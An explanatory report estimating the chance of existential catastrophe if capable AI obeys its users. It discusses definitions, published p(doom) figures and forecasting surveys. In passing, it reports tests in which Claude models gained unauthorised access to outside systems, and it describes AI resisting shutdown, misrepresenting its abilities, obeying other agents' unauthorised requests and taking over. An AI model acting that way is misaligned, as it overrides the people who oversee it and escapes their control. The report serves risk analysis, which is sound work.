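# How probable is an existential catastrophe if capable AI does what people ask of it?

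## What the question means: cooperative AI and degrees of disaster

The question is how probable it is that human civilisation will still come to a permanent end if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes very capable and reliably does what the people directing it intend. It covers the harm that people could do, to others or to themselves, with such AI. Much of the writing on AI and human survival is instead about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built or run them. The question assumes that this does not happen.

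A small group that wants to kill as many people as it can might ask an AI system to run a research programme for a new weapon. The system does this well, reading the literature, planning the experiments and correcting the group's mistakes, and the weapon kills thousands of people, perhaps far more. The AI never deceives its users or seeks power for itself. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* discusses a case of this kind alongside an extinction-level war fought with aligned AI and a totalitarian order that AI has made too stable to fall. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such misuse can begin with a system "working exactly as intended".

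"Very capable" means that AI matches or exceeds the best human experts at most intellectual work, including research and planning. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes as far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. In symbols, the quantity in question is a conditional probability:

P(existential catastrophe | all capable AI is cooperative)

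The bar stands for "given that". An existential catastrophe is an event or process that permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. The word "all" means that one company's obedient system does not satisfy the condition if a rival's system is out of control. The probability covers catastrophes from any cause, so a nuclear war that would have happened without AI adds to it, and a vaccine that AI helps to invent lowers it.

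The question's condition is hypothetical, since AI in 2026 does not reliably do what people ask. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes questioned the methodology of Anthropic's report on the risk from such misbehaviour but agreed that the risk is low.

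### Four senses of "cooperative"

From here on, "cooperative AI" means obedient AI, which tries to do what the person directing it wants. Such a system can still make mistakes. If it closes the wrong hospital ward because it misread the manager's instructions, it still counts as cooperative. It also doesn't have to share its user's values. It might follow orders because it has the same aims as its user, or because it gets something in return, as a hired worker does. The question includes the word "reliably" because a system that obeys in return for something might stop when it gets a better offer, just as a hired worker can leave.

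Carlsmith defines the opposite case. In his terms, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power, for instance by resisting shutdown or misrepresenting its abilities, and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. If a developer builds a system that secretly serves the developer at the customer's expense, the system is not rogue by this definition, though the customer would hardly call it cooperative. It makes sense to include such cases in a question about humanity's survival, because the AI is still doing what the person directing it wants.

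Some companies offer AI that obeys within limits and refuses harmful requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in a reply that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons, and that its filters also stop enough legitimate work that biologists joke about them. If every capable system behaved like this, the group in the opening example would get little help. The probability of catastrophe would then depend on who writes the list of forbidden requests and who can remove it. A state, for example, could commission a version without the list. Refusals also do little to prevent harm that no single request reveals, such as people gradually coming to depend on systems that nobody can replace. Still, other things equal, catastrophe should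 be at least as probable with AI that merely obeys as with AI that also refuses harmful requests.

AI that serves the interests of humanity as a whole is a much stronger assumption. The nearest term in Carlsmith's essay is "complete alignment", which means that superintelligent AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Such an AI would refuse to help terrorists and dictators, and might well work against them. The risk that someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe would then be close to zero, almost by definition. Honest mistakes would still be possible, including mistakes about what humanity's interests are. If AI systems that accept no correction acted on such a mistake worldwide, the result could be a permanent disaster. Carlsmith does not think people need complete alignment to gain the main benefits of superintelligence.

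AI systems can also cooperate with one another, which is different from obeying people and is studied in a research field called "cooperative AI". Two obedient systems serving rival armies will fight because that is their job. If they cooperated with each other instead, they might settle the armies' conflict or conspire against both sides. Developers treat some cooperation of this kind as a fault. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for example, lists tests of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. In this sense of "cooperative", the question would be whether dealings between AI systems calm human conflicts or escape human control.

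### Three cases that strain the definition

An obedient AI that helps a mass murderer counts as cooperative, wrong as the word sounds there. If "cooperative" meant "harmless", cooperative AI could not cause a catastrophe by definition. Carlsmith classifies such cases the same way. If a doomsday cult deploys an AI to destroy the world, the AI has not gone rogue, even though it behaves just as a rogue AI might. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue either, but it would if it ignored the dictator's instructions or refused to hand back the army.

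Two disasters that look identical from the outside can be classified differently, one as misuse and the other as takeover, depending on whether the AI was following orders. The classification can also change partway through a disaster. If a cult orders an AI to cause a disaster, then repents and orders it to stop, and the AI carries on, what began as misuse has become something closer to takeover. Anyone who counts AI disasters has to decide which kind to count. At least one set of prediction-market questions on deaths from AI excludes cases where the AI follows an authorised person's orders, which are the cases this report considers.

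Intentions can also be unclear. Carlsmith imagines a developer whose written rules imply, in a situation nobody foresaw, that the AI should lie about itself. There may be no good answer to whether the developer intended the lie. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty mostly disappears for the worst outcomes. If the letter of the rules implied killing everyone, the people who wrote them would have rejected that after a moment's thought, so they did not intend it.

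A harder case is a cooperative AI whose operator tells it to build an uncooperative successor. The operator need not be malicious. Someone in a hurry might ask for the most powerful system possible and ignore a warning that the system may not obey. Carlsmith hopes for AI that will help make the next generation safe or say that it cannot, but an obedient AI cannot make people act on its warning.

The builder in this story has kept to the definition, but its successor has not. Because the condition covers all capable AI, it fails once the successor is running. If the successor then seizes power for ends that nobody gave it, that is AI takeover, which lies outside the question. If a cult orders a machine that will kill, and it kills, the machine has done what its designer intended, and the case is misuse. Excluding takeover by successors makes the answer lower. Someone who wants to know how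 safe the world becomes once the *first* capable systems obey must also account for the chance that later ones do not.

In the last case, no one intends harm. People put AI in charge of companies, then courts and police forces, because it does the work better, and the AI does what they ask. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as loss of control if no one manipulated or coerced the people who made it, though he adds that the outcome can still be bad. Because the AI is cooperative, any resulting harm falls within the question. Whether the transfer is a catastrophe depends on whether people can take the power back. An AI that would return control on request still meets the definition of cooperative AI if people never ask. It also matters whose consent counts, because a government can hand over powers that its citizens would have kept.

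### From fifty deaths to the end of history

Researchers who ask about AI disasters use the same few words for very different thresholds of severity. The survivor figures below assume a world population of about 8.3 billion.

| Threshold | Usual name | People still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Major harm event | Nearly everyone |
| More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses | "Catastrophic" outcome | Up to 99.99% |
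| More than 10% of people die within five years | Global catastrophe | Fewer than 7.5 billion |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Extinction, in a loose sense | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Tiny population or economy for a million years | Unrecoverable collapse | Some, but they never rebuild |
| Humanity loses influence over its future for good | Permanent disempowerment | Possibly everyone |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the same panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) about both the 50-death threshold and the 10% threshold. The 10% threshold requires almost 17 million times as many deaths. The gap is even wider because $100 billion in damage also meets the lower threshold, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

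The same $100 billion threshold appears in the expert study that MIT Sloan reports, where an outcome was "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above that amount or comparable harm. The same cyberattack could therefore be a major harm event in one survey and a catastrophe in another. The severity scale that MIT FutureTech published for the study puts a million deaths, about one person in 8,300, in the same top category as an existential threat to humanity. When an expert gives that category a probability of 10%, nobody can tell how much of the 10%, if any, is for extinction.

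Extinction in the strict sense leaves no one alive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, used a looser threshold of 5,000 survivors, but even that is hard to reach. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 83 million people, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 830,000, more than 160 times the threshold.

One forecasting project used a definition of collapse that some of the people most worried about AI had accepted. Either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years without a break, or the population stays below 1 million for as long, with the period starting before 2100 in both cases. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, and a million years is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Nobody alive today could check such a forecast, but the million-year threshold is still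 useful because it makes forecasters distinguish an unrecoverable collapse from one that is only very long, such as a dark age of ten thousand years.

Sienicki and Sienicki prefer a test of function to a number. They ask whether survivors could regain the capacities that a viable civilisation needs, though these might look nothing like today's institutions. They note that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The weakness of their test is that two careful people could apply it to the same ruined world and disagree. The million-year rule is exact, but applying it requires forecasting much further ahead than anyone can with any skill.

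Permanent disempowerment is even harder to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki require that humanity lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it, so neither heavy reliance on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. They represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but warn that this is shorthand and not a calibrated scale. Counting deaths would not measure disempowerment either, because people could be numerous, healthy and prosperous but no longer have any power to change their world.

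### What makes a catastrophe existential

The last three rows of the table show the outcomes that count as existential, with strict extinction in place of the 5,000-survivor threshold. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths, so a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might count as existential even if it took power without violence. A plague that killed four billion people would not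 count under either definition if the survivors rebuilt.

Under Bostrom's wording, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if a flourishing civilisation of machines replaced humans, because Earth-originating intelligence would have survived, perhaps with its potential intact. Sienicki and Sienicki address this by assuming that, in the scenarios they consider, the end of the human species also ends the prospects that matter. Human extinction counts as existential in this report on the same assumption.

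Both definitions also cover some futures that the table leaves out. Martin describes futures that look pleasant but fall far short of what was possible, for example because mediocre values became fixed or animals went on suffering. Whether such a future "drastically curtails" anyone's potential depends more on moral philosophy than on forecasting. It counts here only if people have also lost the ability to change course.

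The three existential outcomes can overlap, so their separate probabilities are not enough to determine the probability that at least one occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a probability of 1%, unrecoverable collapse 1% and permanent disempowerment 2%. The probability of at least one is then between 2%, the largest of the three, and 4%, their sum. The exact figure depends on how likely the outcomes are to occur together, for example if a disempowered humanity later dies out.

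An estimate can depend more on which outcomes count as existential catastrophe than on the arithmetic. The million-year definition excludes disempowerment. One critic thought it captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe expected from AI takeover, because people can lose control without the economy or population shrinking. The missing share could be larger or smaller with cooperative AI, but a survey that covers only deaths and collapse cannot measure it.

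## Published estimates and what they say about cooperative AI

Most published probabilities of an AI disaster combine AI takeover with everything else that could go wrong, so they don't show how much of the risk would remain if AI did what people asked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven of the personal estimates often called "p(doom)", ranging from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others use it to mean any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is listed at 46%, but AI takeover accounts for less than half of that.

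### Christiano's figures with takeover removed

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for several bad outcomes, so AI takeover can be subtracted from his total. That total, which has three parts, is his 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
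| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Some other irreversible failure, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

If takeover does not happen, 78 of the 100 percentage points remain, and 24 of those 78 still end in irreversible failure:

P(irreversible failure | no takeover) = (9 + 15) / (100 − 22) = 24/78 ≈ 31%

The same division gives the probability that most people die:

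P(most people die | no takeover) = 9/78 ≈ 12%

By "most people" Christiano means more than half of humanity. He treated a disaster on that scale as about as probable as extinction, but later said he was not sure this was right. The 12% is therefore not a probability of extinction, and the 31% may include some disasters from which the survivors would recover. About 19 points of the 31% are outcomes in which most people survive but the world has gone permanently wrong. Christiano's examples are dystopia, people driving themselves crazy, and people making unwise commitments. He thinks the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against failures like these, because no outside feedback corrects them.

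The absence of takeover is an imperfect proxy for cooperative AI, because a system might disobey and fail, or do great damage before people shut it down. Some of Christiano's 24 points may be disasters of that kind, but correcting for them probably changes the estimate only slightly. If AI disobeys without taking over in 10 of the 78 points, and half of those 10 end in irreversible failure, then 68 points remain with cooperative AI, of which 19 end badly, or 28%.

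A bigger difficulty is that a world without takeover is probably better run than average. It may have avoided takeover because its developers were careful or its governments competent, and the same qualities would help against war and terrorism. Assuming that all capable AI is cooperative also brings in the reckless worlds that would otherwise have ended in takeover. If half of those worlds, which account for the 22 points, ended in some other irreversible failure, the total would be 24 + 11, or 35%. However, people could use reliably obedient AI for defence and advice in ways they could not use AI that merely fails to take over, and this would lower the total.

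Christiano also splits the 22% into 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by the smarter systems that those systems build. Someone who expects the first capable systems to obey, but is less sure about their successors, would exclude only the 15%. That leaves 85 percentage points, of which 31 (7 + 9 + 15) end in irreversible failure, a probability of 36%.

None of these results is precise enough to justify two digits. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If his total probability of irreversible failure varied over that range while takeover stayed at 22%, the probability of irreversible failure given no takeover would range from 14% to 56%. He added that only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his day job. He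 did not recommend deferring to that number, and still less to the others, which matter most for cooperative AI.

### Other estimates that separate the causes

A much lower figure comes from a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The reviewer estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, by multiplying the chances of failure at five stages, from whether anyone builds superintelligence to whether it could kill everyone. The reviewer also put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI in the near future at about 8%, but gave no similar derivation for that figure.

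Removing the 2.6% hardly changes the other figure, since 8/97.4 is still about 8%. That is roughly a quarter of the 31% from Christiano's numbers, though part of the gap may arise because the reviewer considered only the near future and harm done with AI. Both Christiano and the reviewer think the disasters that could happen with cooperative AI are more likely than takeover, by 24% to 22% for Christiano and by about three to one for the reviewer.

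A commenter who replied to Christiano reversed that balance, giving 24% to takeover and only another 7% to other existential disasters. If there is no takeover, the probability of such a disaster is then 7/76, or about 9%. But the commenter also gave 33% to outcomes that fit none of the categories, which is over two-fifths of the 76% without takeover. The commenter's answer could be close to the reviewer's or well above Christiano's, depending on how many of those outcomes are bad.

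For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In two of the scenarios, war and misuse, people deliberately cause the catastrophe. The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

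War and misuse together therefore get 20% to 25%. Medians need not add up to 100%, and these six add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Scaling them up to 100% raises the share for war and misuse to roughly 30%. A researcher who accepted that share and assigned a 10% probability to an AI-caused existential catastrophe would attribute about 3 percentage points of it to war and misuse. The share for cooperative AI could be higher, because obedient AI might also contribute to the "other" category. Individual answers in the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* varied greatly around the medians, so any given person's share could be far from 30%.

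The most direct published figure for deliberate human use comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the expert study that MIT Sloan reported. The study used the Delphi method with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. In each round the experts gave ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous answers and could then revise their own. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030. One category, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon.

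| Source of catastrophe by late 2030 | With no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

On these figures, the experts thought people using AI as a weapon were slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI pursuing the wrong goals. This comparison is more useful than the probabilities themselves, because the study defines a catastrophe broadly. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts considered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The $100 billion threshold for financial losses is not very high either. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. In a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute forecast, experts gave a one-in-four chance that this figure would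 reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Losses from five years of such crime could pass the threshold.

The scale itself also seems to have pushed the answers up. Even with safeguards, all 24 risks kept a probability of at least 5%, including users' exposure to toxic content. These figures are averages across the panel, which a few very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against adding the categories together, because the catastrophes overlap and the panel did not estimate the chance of at least one occurring. For comparison, they cite forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills at least 800 million people. Raising the threshold from a million deaths or a large financial loss to 800 million deaths lowers the estimate by a factor of 60 or more.

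### Forecasts of mass death

From June to October 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives these medians for disasters from any cause by 2100.

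| Group | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The estimates for separate causes are more informative about cooperative AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. The last two do not require a disobedient AI, and together they come to less than 0.1%. Domain experts gave nuclear war 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. Neither group's figures are estimates for a world with cooperative AI. The 0.38% doesn't distinguish AI that disobeys from AI that helps a murderer, and a forecaster could reasonably have counted a pathogen designed with AI under either AI or engineered pathogens.

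*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a newer panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause a major harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050, assuming that AI becomes very capable. Superforecasters gave 70% and members of the public 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon was in a lower tier with transport accidents. Most of these causes of harm could occur with cooperative AI.

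The same experts gave far lower probabilities for a global catastrophe.

| AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, so it meets the definition of capable AI. The experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high if progress is that fast. Forecasters gave as a reason that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

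The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask how much of this risk comes from takeover, but its forecasts can be used to set rough limits on the risk that would remain if AI were cooperative. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Cooperative AI would reduce that to about 5% if every AI-related catastrophe in the forecast came from takeover, and leave it at 15% if none did. Both limits assume that cooperation removes takeover and changes nothing else. They also concern the death of a tenth of humanity, which is far less severe than extinction.

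*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project in which discussion narrowed such differences only a little. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical read, argued and made forecasts. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the worried group 31. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group, which is still more than 160 times as high. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

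The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. Much of their disagreement was about AI's goals, including how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. The developments that would most change the worried group's minds mostly concerned alignment, while the sceptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Assuming that AI is cooperative would remove the worried group's main concern, so its 20% estimate should fall a long way. The sceptics' 0.12% has less room to fall, so the two groups would probably end up closer together. They would still disagree about how hard it is to kill every human and how well society would respond, which matter just as much when AI is following people's orders.

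The groups were closer on a wider set of bad outcomes. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics spread that probability over centuries, and their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore leaves out much of the risk the sceptics see.

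### Surveys of researchers and safety leaders

The most often quoted estimate from AI researchers is 5%. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts wrote in 2023 to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
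|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers cannot be used to estimate the risk from AI that people do control. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI is 10%, while the median for extinction from AI by any cause is 5%, so subtracting the first from the second gives minus 5%. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Perhaps the mention of a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

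The same researchers did worry about harm that people might do with AI. When they rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same percentage did so for authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. They were rating concern rather than probability, so a researcher could call a scenario extremely concerning because it would be terrible, even if they thought it unlikely.

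A February 2026 survey, taken before a summit on existential security, gives a much higher number. Attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including AI takeover. It left "disempowerment" undefined, and attendees interpreted the word differently. One attendee would not count a future without today's humans if those humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and not necessarily bad.

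These attendees took the dangers of obedient AI seriously. When asked how resources should be reallocated, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to go towards the risk of people using AI to take power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The attendees leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to misaligned AI. However, their answers show which risk they thought the field was neglecting, which isn't necessarily the larger one.

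### Who answers the question

The median estimate for nearly the same question depends heavily on who answers it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, answering a version of the AI Impacts question, had a median between 40% and 60% before the event, compared with 5% for the researchers surveyed earlier. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most, though the paper also mentions a change in the wording and two years of AI progress as possible reasons for the difference. The summit had a similar problem. One critic pointed out that the organisers had partly chosen people who shared their outlook, and had then circulated essays urging more work on human takeover. The organisers accepted the first point but doubted that the essays had much effect, because many people probably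 answered before reading them.

Forecasting contests are also subject to selection effects. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, the project's funder and effective altruists recommended the worried experts. That suits a study of disagreement, but the 20% estimate shouldn't be taken as the view of AI experts in general.

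Critics have made the same complaint about the big survey of researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked it to effective altruism and reported the objection that speculation about the future draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts has a good reply on the narrower question of bias in who responded. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Most importantly, the median estimate was also 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part out of fear.

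Even strong response bias would leave a good deal of concern among researchers. In another question from the same survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If researchers with that view had been three times as likely to respond as the others, they would still make up about 17% of all researchers surveyed.

Selection can also skew estimates the other way, by including people who know AI well but have never studied its dangers. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That might make low estimates less informative, but familiarity with the subject seems to change estimates only modestly. Among the AI Impacts respondents, those who had thought a lot about it gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. The main problem here remains that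 the researchers' 5% estimate covers both obedient and disobedient AI.

### How the question is worded

The most striking effect of wording comes from a survey of the public connected with the XPT. Some participants first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. The examples and the format changed together, so their effects can't be separated. In a discussion of the results, one reader blamed the percentage format, because people mostly see percentages used for events of middling probability. Another thought the examples of rare events had lowered the answers.

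Experts seem unlikely to react as strongly. If they did, almost every figure in this field would be worthless. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that most of the experts had formed their views beforehand and that superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. AI Impacts adds that a person who believes in a 0.0001% chance and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody in the exchange could point to a test on experts. A much weaker effect would still matter for the smallest forecasts. If superforecasters' answers shifted by a factor of ten with the format, 0.38% could as easily have been 0.04%.

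Organisers can also cause confusion when they report the answers. One question in an earlier wave of LEAP in effect asked panellists to predict other people's judgements, which can produce a very different forecast from asking what will happen. After a reader objected to how the results were reported, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both its report and its announcement, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

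### What the 2025 accuracy check tested

Some of the XPT's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. The forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
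|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This counts against the XPT's long-term forecasts about AI, because a forecaster who expected slow progress in 2022 had less reason to fear an AI catastrophe by 2100 than the same person would have now. LEAP gives a rough idea of the size of the correction, since its experts' figure for a global catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. If the same factor applied to extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38% from AI would become about 2%, still far below the 20% of the worried group in the later project.

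The check doesn't show that the more worried forecasters were right about catastrophe, because scores in mathematics and reading measure what AI can do, not how many people will want to use it to kill or how well others will defend themselves. The forecasters did overestimate progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. Superforecasters made larger errors than experts about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that could be scored.

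The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. The best forecasters of the first few years were about as worried as the worst. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. That rule would have been right about human extinction every year so far, but this record does not rule out extinction in the future.

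More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The answer will be further evidence about who understood the pace of AI, but little evidence about whether 1% or 6% was the better probability for extinction by 2100, since both groups expected the world to survive to 2030.

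## From serious harm to extinction, step by step

To estimate the existential risk from a global catastrophe, one needs the probability that it happens and the probability that humanity never recovers from it. Permanent losses that come about without mass death need a number of their own. Sienicki and Sienicki put the three together:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

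Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment, given that the catastrophe has happened. If people survive a plague but then lose their freedom for good, the outcome is still existential. The equation follows from the rules of probability and doesn't require the steps to be independent. Its users have to define "catastrophe", which here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

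### A worked example

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative. Suppose the probability of a global catastrophe is 5%, Q is 90%, and the probability of an existential outcome by the other route is 3%. The total is then 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.03, or 3.5%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Through catastrophe | Other route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
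| P(catastrophe) doubles to 10% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| P(catastrophe) falls to 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.1% |
| Q falls to 50% | 2.5% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Q rises to 99% | 0.05% | 3% | 3.05% |
| Other route doubles to 6% | 0.5% | 6% | 6.5% |
| Other route falls to 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The other route accounts for six-sevenths of the original total. The catastrophe route would match it only if Q fell to 40% or the probability of catastrophe rose to 30%. Christiano's estimates also give the other route more weight, at 15 percentage points to 9. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is nearly impossible would put the other route close to zero, and their total would then depend mainly on the probability of catastrophe and on Q.

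Q can fall even when better safeguards reduce the risk, so it is not a reliable measure of safety. Suppose that smaller catastrophes account for 4 of the 5 percentage points and become permanent 2.5% of the time, while severe catastrophes account for the other point and become permanent 40% of the time. That gives the original 0.5% risk, with Q at 90%. If better safeguards then prevent half of the smaller catastrophes, the risk falls to 0.45%, but Q also falls, to 85%, because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the products.

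### Escalation probabilities in the forecasts

Dividing the forecast probability of extinction by that of catastrophe gives an escalation probability, the chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. This is a rough estimate of 1 − Q, at least for extinction. The medians below, for 2100, come from a post on the XPT that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Cause and group | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
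|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

By these ratios, superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear one. Takeover probably explains much of the difference, because a hostile AI could keep looking for survivors, while a nuclear war ends when the weapons or the people firing them run out. If AI is cooperative, many of the catastrophes it contributes to would be wars and epidemics, so the chance that they escalate to extinction may be closer to 2% than to 18%. It could be higher than 2%, since AI might help people make deadlier weapons.

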